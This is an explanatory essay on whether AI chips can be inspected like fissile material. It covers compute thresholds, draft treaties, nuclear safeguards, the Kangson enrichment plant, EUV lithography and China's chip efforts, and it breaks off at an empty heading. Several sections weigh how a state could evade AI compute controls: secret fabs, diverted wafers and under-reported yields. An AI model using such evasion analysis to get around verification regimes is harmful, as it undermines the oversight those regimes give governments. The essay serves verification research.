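# AI chips compared with fissile material: what inspectors could detect and what they could not

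## The comparison between AI chips and fissile material

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states use such material only for peaceful purposes. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept these checks. The checks, called safeguards, consist of declarations by the state, measurements and inspections. In recent years, some researchers, company heads and officials have proposed overseeing advanced artificial intelligence in a similar way, by tracing, counting and inspecting AI chips, the processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running large AI models.

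No agreement to inspect AI chips is in force, so there is no record of chip inspections to learn from. There is half a century of experience with nuclear inspections, and some argue that chips resemble uranium closely enough for that experience to carry over. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) devotes an appendix to that argument and calls the analogy imperfect but encouraging. That description seems about right for parts of the analogy and too generous for others.

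### Two production chains

The nuclear chain begins with uranium ore. Mills crush the ore and leach the metal out of it to make yellowcake, a concentrated uranium powder. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising that share, to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The usual machine for the job is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that drives the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant passes the gas through thousands of them. (A second route to a bomb runs through plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and which a reprocessing plant separates out chemically.)

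Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the amount of material at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb: 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. By the standard formula, a plant that starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste needs about 5,400 SWU to produce one significant quantity at 90% enrichment. Roughly three quarters of that work is done by the time the uranium reaches 4%, an ordinary level for reactor fuel. Civilian plants therefore worry inspectors a good deal. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an operator can rearrange the centrifuges that make fuel to make weapon-usable uranium.

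The AI chain begins with silicon and many other materials. Chip factories, called fabs, print circuits onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Leading-edge fabs make the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues set the threshold for high-end chips at the 7-nanometre generation, a trade label that no longer matches any dimension on the chip. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

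The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a common reference point for finished AI chips. It performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, per second. People express totals across different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents.

Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres, where developers use them to train models. During a training run, the chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, which are stored in a file after training. Anyone who wants to run the model needs that file. The size of a run is its total FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about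 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a single H100 more than 120 years at full speed. Running the finished model to produce outputs, called inference, takes much less computing power. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips.

Algorithmic efficiency also complicates the AI chain. It measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If it doubles, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP reaches a capability that used to take 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

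Sastry and colleagues line the two chains up as follows:

| | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Uranium ore | Silicon and other materials |
| First process | Mining and milling | Fabrication |
| Intermediate product | Yellowcake | Chips |
| Second process | Enrichment | Training |
| Result | Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | A model below or above some level of capability |

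The nuclear and AI chains are both long, difficult and expensive, and both end in something with peaceful and harmful uses. The paper adds that a number can express quality in each case, such as the level of enrichment or the operations a chip performs per watt. These measures don't quite correspond, because enrichment describes the end product of the nuclear chain, whereas operations per watt describes a chip, which is only halfway down the AI chain. For the end product of the AI chain, the table lists "some level of capability", with no unit.

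### Four properties of compute

Compute, the field's word for computing power, is one of three technical inputs to an AI system, alongside data and algorithms. Skilled people must combine all three. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute the input governments can most easily control.

*Detectability.* Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s in 2023. Each standard cabinet of eight chips draws 10.2 kW, so the cluster draws more than 25 MW, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Power draw on that scale is a signature, a measurable trace of current or past activity.

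AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another. Ideas have neither property. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

AI chips are quantifiable because inspectors can count them and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.

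The last property is the concentration of the supply chain, in which ASML's position is the extreme case.

The paper grades the inputs and the output of training on all four properties. Compute scores "high" on each. Data, algorithms and the trained model all score "low" on detectability, and the model also scores "low" on quantifiability. These grades are expert judgements, not measurements. They apply to compute in bulk, and the paper would leave small-scale computing out of any controls. It also acknowledges that a builder could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts.

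The ease of controlling AI chips would matter little if compute did not affect what AI systems can do, but the evidence that it does is fairly strong. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months, and that developers kept paying for more because larger training runs reliably produced better models. They also note that some specialised systems have shown impressive abilities with far less compute. A nuclear bomb cannot be built without fissile material, while a capable model is only harder to build without a very large cluster.

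### Why nuclear safeguards follow the material

States built nuclear inspection mainly around uranium and plutonium, rather than scientists, blueprints, missile parts or conventional explosives. The main reason, according to Baker, is that acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both elements are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Historical work cited by Sastry and colleagues also supports the focus on material, since access to weapon designs has often not been enough for a state to build a weapon.

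If an agency knows where all the uranium and plutonium in a country is, it knows that none has gone into a weapon, and it doesn't need to know what the country's physicists have worked out. States declare their material and its location. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples for laboratories, and leave seals and cameras behind. Enrichment also scatters distinctive particles of uranium, which inspectors can pick up by wiping surfaces with a cloth.

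A well-known weakness of the method is that it can miss material the state never declared. Before 1991, Iraq came close to a weapon with a secret programme in buildings next to declared ones. Dozens of states later agreed to Additional Protocols, which give the IAEA much wider rights to look for hidden sites. Baker finds no known major failure of these stronger safeguards. Inspectors at a hidden site still hope to find nuclear material or its residue.

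### Whether a chip is the uranium or the centrifuge

The table above puts chips in the same row as yellowcake, although training doesn't turn chips into something else. Sastry and colleagues correct this in a footnote, noting that a chip is the physical place where data is processed. A chip processing data therefore resembles a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. If we extend their correction, FLOP corresponds to SWU (both measure effort), a fab corresponds to a workshop that builds centrifuges, and the file of weights corresponds to the enriched uranium.

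An inspector learns less from counting AI chips than from measuring stocks of fissile material. If a state takes 25 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a declared store, the accounts no longer balance. If a company uses 20,000 declared chips for a forbidden training run, every chip is still in its rack the next morning and the accounts still balance. Counting chips is useful because it can show that none have left for a secret site, but it can't show what the chips were used for.

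At an enrichment plant, inspectors can also check the feed and the product, since uranium has a weight and a measurable enrichment both when it enters and when it leaves. In AI, the feed is data, much of it text from the public internet, which any number of people can hold at the same time. The product is a computer file, and Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to a developer releasing it. AI inspectors can therefore physically check the machines but have little ability to check what passes through them. Calling chips "the uranium of AI" wrongly implies that AI inspectors have the nuclear inspector's best source of evidence, which is measurements of the feed and product.

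Nuclear practice offers only limited precedent for relying on the monitoring of machines. Ordinary safeguards agreements centre on material. The 2015 agreement with Iran also had the IAEA continuously monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones. Baker describes this as an extension of the usual safeguards to extra types of facility. The provisions had expiry dates of 10 to 25 years, and the parties complied for some years before the agreement collapsed.

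Negotiators cared about Iran's centrifuges because enrichment capacity largely determines breakout time, the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. A plant with a capacity of 5,400 SWU a year would need about a year starting from natural uranium, or about three months starting from 4% fuel. The same kind of calculation works for chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, 20,000 H100s perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP a second and pass 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would forbid training, in about 35 hours. But treaty drafters chose the 10^24 FLOP limit, while the 5,400 SWU figure comes from the physics of isotopes and bombs.

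### Who uses the comparison and who rejects it

The comparison is popular well beyond the specialist literature. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has backed an AI body similar to the IAEA, as have Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the agency as an example to follow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" dwell on its limits as well as its attractions.

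Baker is among the more hopeful writers, but he considers only rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. He argues that the foreseeable difficulties of checking such rules could be reduced to a level that states managed in the nuclear case, if two conditions are met. Someone has to develop ways of checking chips that are secure, affordable and protective of private data, and states have to set up a modest inspection system early so that they can strengthen it later. He also acknowledges differences between the two cases, including the lack of any obvious AI counterpart to particle sampling and the fact that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify what a piece of software or hardware is doing.

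Two draft treaties turn the comparison into rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The later and more detailed draft is that of Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It relies on compute thresholds, meaning numbers of FLOP or cluster sizes above which a rule applies:

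- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access to them. Scher and colleagues do not think controlling chips alone would be enough, so they also propose restricting research into better algorithms.

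On the other side, Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept one important likeness, that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, and reject most of the rest. They stress that private firms in many countries develop AI, and they would put the main effort into norms of behaviour, on the model of the agreement by which American and Soviet warships kept their distance at sea. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison more completely. Their essay, which appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers, makes three objections:

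- AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most consequential use of nuclear fission is a weapon.
- AI has no excludable input to match plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, competitors may learn to make them, and better algorithms can partly stand in for them.
- The strategic value of AI is continuous, and that of a nuclear weapon is binary.

The point about inputs directly contradicts Sastry and colleagues, since excludability is one of their four properties. Hatz takes a position between the camps. She thinks critics who list differences miss part of the analogy's use, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The comparison between chips and fissile material meets that modest standard.

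### No significant quantity for AI

Horowitz and Kahn use "binary value" to mean that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even the oldest and crudest one changes its standing. AI is more like engines or electricity, which become more valuable as they improve, with no single decisive step. Klyman and Piliero include a similar point in their list of differences, that AI has advantages that do not plateau.

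The IAEA uses the significant quantity to judge how much missing material should cause alarm, and therefore how precisely and how often it has to measure. The exact figure is a convention, and a skilled designer could build a bomb with less. But physics limits disagreement about the figure to a fairly narrow range, because a bomb needs a runaway chain reaction, which cannot happen below a critical mass.

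AI training has no known equivalent to the minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they chose low thresholds because setting them too high could do enormous harm. Several existing models are a little above their proposed limit, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which each used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues give 10^26 as an example of a regulatory threshold, which is a hundred times the proposed limit. Estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb, about 25 kg, don't vary nearly that much. Comparing the two training thresholds is slightly unfair, since governments have used thresholds like 10^26 to trigger scrutiny rather than to ban training.

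The right threshold for compute also changes over time, whereas what 25 kilograms of uranium-235 can do stays the same. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on training compute like MIRI's and asks when signatories should relax it. He proposes raising it gradually, with each increase made only once the conditions the parties agreed on are met. He also observes that a cap would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models trained under it. A cap fixed in FLOP therefore becomes looser as algorithms grow more efficient, even if the signatories never raise it.

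The AI Frontiers essay makes one exception for superintelligence, which might give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. The value of AI would then have a binary step, making the stakes more like those of nuclear weapons. This wouldn't help inspectors much, because nobody can say how many FLOP separate today's models from that step.

A limit on chips or FLOP may still be verifiable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed ceilings on missiles and warheads that physics did not determine, and Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of the systems that checked them. In this respect, an AI agreement would resemble those treaties more than the NPT, because the parties would negotiate a number and then check compliance.

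AI inspectors would lack a principled measure of how much cheating matters. An IAEA inspector who cannot account for 100 grams of plutonium knows that the gap is one eightieth of a significant quantity. If an AI inspector could not account for 100 H100s, those chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in a little under ten months at 40% of top speed. Whether the resulting model would be dangerous depends on the algorithms and data available at the time.

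So the choice of limit is political, and inspectors have to check compliance with whatever limit is chosen. Fabs, chips and data centres are physical objects. Computations happen inside them, and algorithms and weights can leave them as files or in someone's head. Inspection depends on which of these leave something measurable, and on how small or well hidden each has to be before measurement fails.

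## Hiding a chip factory and hiding an enrichment plant

A state that wants to avoid inspectors altogether can build its own plant in secret. A small enrichment plant fits into an ordinary industrial building, whereas a chip factory is far larger and depends on machines from a handful of companies. Secret chip production is therefore easier to detect, although less so if the state doesn't care what its chips cost.

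### How small an enrichment plant can be

Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, describes a plant that would make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. It would need about 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani design with steel rotors. Each does about 5 SWU of work a year and draws 200 watts, so the whole plant has a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and needs about 200 kW. It would cover about 500 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court. (Its output falls just short of a significant quantity, because a tenth of the 25 kg is uranium-238.)

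Enrichment used to be much harder to hide. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, writes that at its wartime peak the plant employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres (178,000 square metres) under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit (reprinted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that fitted into a school cafeteria, ran off a single diesel generator and made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thinks such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Centrifuges use one fiftieth as much electricity as gaseous diffusion, according to Boyer (2014), *Safeguards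 at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a set of lecture slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

A centrifuge plant uses little power, so it gives off little heat. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) give about 160 watts per square metre for a typical plant, similar to a catering business, and say that infrared imaging cannot distinguish it. Habib's figures imply 400 watts, still far below the 10,000 of a gaseous diffusion plant. Leaks are also hard to detect, because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect the escaping gas from more than a few kilometres away. Air sampling could therefore confirm a suspected site, but it isn't a practical way to find an unknown one.

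Habib also considered detecting centrifuges by the magnetic field of the motors that spin their rotors. This field weakens with the cube of the distance, so it drops to an eighth when the distance doubles, and lightning around the world adds noise at the same frequencies. By Habib's calculation, a detector could pick up 1,000 unshielded centrifuges from one to two kilometres away. Motor casings of 10 mm aluminium would cut the range to between 70 and 150 metres, and 50 mm casings to less than 10 metres. Habib checked the formula against a computer fan, not a centrifuge, so the exact distances are uncertain. But even under much more favourable assumptions, the method would not work at long range.

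### Who could build one

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could now make basic 1960s-type centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials. The paper bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies.

The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a 1960 estimate by the American contractor Union Carbide that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to start producing highly enriched uranium. The company gave countries such as Israel or Brazil six and a half years, and Cuba or Egypt about eight, with help from a more advanced country. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people then built and ran a set of linked centrifuges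 within 15 months. In 1964 the company gave a more cautious estimate of eight years for an industrial country with no knowledge of the American work.

The states that later alarmed inspectors mostly had help. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the European company Urenco to Pakistan, and his network later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Iraq's programme floundered until several German engineers joined it. Kemp acknowledges in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq struggled with this. "Nearly all states" may therefore be a little strong, but export controls clearly can't be relied on to stop a competent government from building an enrichment plant the size of a cafeteria.

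### Kangson

North Korea's Kangson plant shows how hard it can be to identify such a building even when analysts know where it is. Construction began in 2001 near Pyongyang, about a kilometre from a major expressway, and the main building looked complete from outside by January 2003. The Diplomat (2018) published the location that July, after a team under Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute found it in satellite images. A US intelligence source told the magazine that the United States had noticed the construction in 2007 but had not suspected a nuclear role until 2010.

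The main hall measures 50 by 110 metres. Lewis's team noted the long perimeter wall, what looked like a monument to a leader's visit, and a roof that stayed clear of snow in eight winter images while neighbouring roofs were white. None of these features is specific to uranium, and Lewis said his team couldn't tell whether the building was an enrichment plant.

38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) made a detailed case that the site was not enriching uranium. Images showed no air-conditioning units, which centrifuge halls need. The windows suggested an upper floor, which could not support the heavy concrete pads that centrifuges usually stand on. Governments watching the site had seen no uranium cylinders come or go, although a plant of that size should move 40 to 60 a year. The article concluded that Kangson probably made centrifuge parts and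 that only an on-site inspection could settle the matter.

The best evidence eventually came from the North Korean government, whose state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges in September 2024. Analysts matched the hall to Kangson, according to NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). The Washington think tank CSIS reports that by June 2025 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, was calling Kangson an undeclared enrichment facility.

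The IAEA has since seen signs that a new annex to the plant began operating in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The agency also identified a new enrichment building at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, by comparing state photographs with satellite images. The photographs show centrifuges on both floors, which weakens 38 North's argument about upper storeys. In November 2026, Grossi reported another extension at Yongbyon, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

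North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and has admitted no inspectors since 2009, so Kangson is not a case of a state fooling inspectors who had access. American intelligence also knew about the site years before the public did. But the site was not publicly identified until about 15 years after its shell was completed, and even then specialists looking at the same images disagreed about what was inside.

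### What a leading-edge fab needs

A modern fab is closer in scale to wartime Oak Ridge. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, said in 2018 that its Fab 18 in Tainan would have more than 160,000 square metres of clean rooms, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Its 2024 plan for three fabs in Arizona came to more than $65 billion and about 6,000 jobs. The table uses a third of the Arizona totals for a single fab and takes most of its enrichment figures from Habib and Kemp.

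| | Small centrifuge plant | Leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 500 m² | More than 160,000 m² of clean rooms (Fab 18, three phases) |
| Power | About 200 kW | Roughly 100 MW or more |
| Cost | As little as $20 million | About $20 billion |
| Staff | A few dozen | About 2,000 |
| Time to build | Under two years (outer shell of Kangson, a much larger plant) | About three and a half years (first Arizona fab) |

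Water is another difference. TSMC expected the first Arizona fab to need about 18 million litres a day before recycling.

The EUV machines are themselves conspicuous. ASML ships around 50 a year, at roughly $200 million each. One machine weighs about 180 tonnes and draws more than a megawatt, at least five times as much power as Habib's entire enrichment plant. But a fab doesn't need many of them. TSMC planned the first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures and a machine can do 2,000 exposures a day, five machines are enough.

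Jacobs explains in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* why extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are so hard to copy. A laser strikes droplets of tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors with nearly atom-perfect coatings direct the light onto the wafer, and only the German company Carl Zeiss can make these mirrors. The light source comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2012, and thousands of other suppliers contribute parts.

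The fab also depends on ASML after delivery. Tin debris gradually fouls the mirror that collects the light, so someone has to replace it, and the machine won't run at production speed without ASML's software. ASML keeps engineers near its customers' fabs for this reason. Most of the other tools in a fab deposit, etch or measure thin layers of material, and many come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

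Hiding a fab of this kind would require concealing a huge building and its power supply. Several foreign companies would also have to keep quiet for years about orders, deliveries and service visits. Hiding Habib's enrichment plant would require nothing comparable.

### A fab built for secrecy

Commercial fabs are enormous because chips are cheaper to make in bulk. A government that only wanted chips for a secret data centre could use a much smaller fab, so comparing Habib's minimal plant with TSMC's largest is a bit unfair.

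A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If 25 of them work, secretly making 100,000 chips a year would take 4,000 wafers, or about 330 a month. Under the assumptions above, a single EUV machine could handle 4,000 wafers a month, about twelve times as many as the secret fab would need.

The minimum size of a fab therefore depends less on how many chips it makes than on the need for at least one of every kind of machine. The Belgian research institute imec develops manufacturing steps for the most advanced processes in about 12,000 square metres of clean rooms. It doesn't make chips in volume there, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much space a full set of tools takes up. The clean rooms cover about 24 times the area of Habib's plant and roughly twice that of the main hall at Kangson. A building of that size would not stand out in an industrial district.

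A secret fab would stand out because of everything that goes into the building. A centrifuge plant uses a thousand copies of one fairly simple machine, and a workshop that can make ten of them can make the rest. A fab needs hundreds of different machines, and losing any one type stops production. This variety is a better safeguard against secret fabs than their floor area, but only while the state cannot make the machines itself.

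### What older lithography can still make

A state without EUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips. The previous generation of equipment uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

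line width = k × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. An immersion machine has an NA of 1.35 and reaches about 38 nanometres in practice. A standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, reaches about 13.

Manufacturers get around the DUV limit by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, a technique called multiple patterning. Two passes reduce 38-nanometre lines to about 19 nanometres, and four passes reduce them to about 10. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used this technique to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023.

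The cost shows up in yield, the share of chips that work. Each extra pass adds processing steps and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, so defects accumulate. In the simplest textbook model, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The size of the chip then matters a great deal:

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip (1 cm²) | AI chip the size of an H100 (8.14 cm²) |
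|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |

Doubling the defect rate barely reduces the output of phone chips but cuts the output of AI chips by more than half. Actual yields are higher than this because designers include spare circuits so that faulty ones can be switched off. Even so, a new Huawei phone is weak evidence that China can make large AI chips in quantity.

Public figures for China's output of AI chips are estimates. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. Nvidia sells millions a year. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) that Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, partly through denser circuit layouts. But in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, Liu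 (2026) sees a limit to how far chipmakers can go with older equipment, particularly as access to DUV machines also tightens.

China has started to replace those machines too. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company without a website, has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still need more testing and are far behind ASML's models.

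### How China's EUV prototype came to light

The main evidence for a Chinese EUV machine is Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), which describes a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Jacobs's summary in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team that included former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and contains parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some bought at auction. It can generate EUV light but has made no working chips. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

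These details come from anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese ministries responded to Reuters. The Tom's Hardware analysis behind the other Jacobs article describes the machine as a nonfunctional patchwork. According to both accounts, it has not produced a chip. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, told foreign journalists in autumn 2026 that China was developing its own EUV equipment, which confirms the effort but not the prototype.

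People with knowledge of the work revealed the project to Reuters, even though engineers had used false names on the site, as Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) notes. The project also left written records. IO+'s *China’s all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) mentions signing bonuses of up to 5 million yuan for former ASML engineers, and eight patents on EUV light sources that one recruit's team filed in 18 months. None of these accounts mentions satellite images, heat or electricity use. The machine stood in Shenzhen for most of a year before the public heard of it, and during that year ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to get that far.

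Iran followed the same pattern. Wood and colleagues point out that non-government sources exposed its secret enrichment programme in 2002, more than 15 years after it began. Intelligence agencies don't publish what they find, so neither case proves that physical detection is useless. A laboratory with one prototype is also much easier to hide than a working fab.

Outsiders can also lose track of finished machines. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026) reports that ASML denied ever shipping one there, and Liu's article says the rumour was ridiculed. The suspicion may well be wrong. But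 there are only a few hundred of these machines in the world, so inspectors with a right to visit each one could have settled the question within weeks.

By autumn 2026, some of the Chinese work was on public display. Landau Flint, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, exhibited an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair (iXBT, *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии*, 2026). The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous running for one model. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts, and staff at the fair expected series production to take another three to five years. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) also considers China well behind ASML.

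A secret programme, however, could use a machine that performs too poorly for a commercial chipmaker. If printing speed is proportional to power, a 15-watt source would print about 100 exposures a day, a twentieth of what a 300-watt source does. At 15 exposures per wafer, that is about 200 wafers a month, enough for 5,000 large chips if 25 on each wafer work. A real machine would produce far fewer, because the light source is only one of its main components and early yields would be poor, but it could still be useful to a government.

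### Undeclared chips from a known fab

A state may not need a secret fab if it can take chips from a declared one. The secret supply of 100,000 chips would require 4,000 wafers, less than 2% of the yearly output of a fab the size of the first one in Arizona. Wafers move around a fab in sealed boxes of 25, so 160 boxes would hold them all. A single wafer can yield more than the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

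In one of the three diversion scenarios in Boyer's slides, a declared plant enriches undeclared uranium to its normal, declared level. The plant looks no different, and the product goes unrecorded. To detect this, inspectors weigh uranium cylinders to within a few kilograms, measure enrichment, and make 4 to 12 unannounced visits a year, with access to the centrifuge hall within two hours.

Some of this would carry over to a chip factory. Inspectors could count the blank wafers that enter a fab and read the exposure logs of its lithography machines. The weak point in the accounts would be yield, the share of chips that work. Only testing can distinguish a working chip from a broken one, and companies guard their yield figures closely. A fab that gets 50% and reports 45% could hide a tenth of its working chips. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the testing or see every reject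 destroyed.

A related leak has already happened. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei. Later estimates put the number of such chips at more than two million. TSMC had presumably recorded every wafer, so the failure was in identifying the customer, and it was discovered only when someone took the product apart.

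Later stages of production give inspectors more chances to detect cheating. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a packaging plant has to mount the chip and memory together. A diverted wafer is of little use without the memory and the packaging. Tracking finished chips after they leave the packaging plant is a separate problem.

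### Whether the concentration will last

Critics of the nuclear comparison, including Horowitz and Kahn, argue that the present control over chip supply is temporary because competitors may learn to make the chips. The history of enrichment gives this argument some support. In 1946 most people thought enrichment required a plant like Oak Ridge, but within about 20 years a few dozen people could do it in a cafeteria. China now has its own immersion DUV machines, a light source on display and apparently a prototype EUV machine.

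The timetable is harder to judge. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first demonstration in 2001 to commercial machines in 2019, by IO+'s count. China can move faster because it knows that the method works and has hired people who built the original. On the other hand, it lacks Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's network of suppliers. Reliable mass production before the early 2030s looks unlikely on this evidence, while a small and wasteful output for the state's own use could come sooner. (Any gains in the efficiency of AI methods would also let a small output go further.)

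Enrichment became easy to hide because the centrifuge replaced gaseous diffusion with a physically simpler process. Lithography machines, by contrast, have become larger, more expensive and more power-intensive with each generation. Nobody yet mass-produces leading-edge chips with a small, simple alternative. A Chinese copy of an ASML machine would still weigh many tonnes and need a clean room full of other equipment.

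If a state made its own chipmaking tools, outsiders would mainly lose information about where it was building fabs. At present, they can find out where advanced fabs are being built by asking ASML and a few American and Japanese companies where they have sent their machines. Those companies' records would not cover fabs equipped with domestic tools. Inspectors would have to start earlier in the supply chain, at the workshops that make the lithography machines, much as the IAEA monitored Iran's centrifuge workshops under the 2015 agreement.

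## Why a chip carries no signature of its own

Finished chips leave the fab in ordinary boxes, and inspectors must then recognise them wherever they turn up. Uranium and plutonium are easier to recognise because their atoms differ measurably from those of other materials. A chip has no such property, so inspectors have to rely on an identity its manufacturer gave it.

### Radiation from uranium and plutonium

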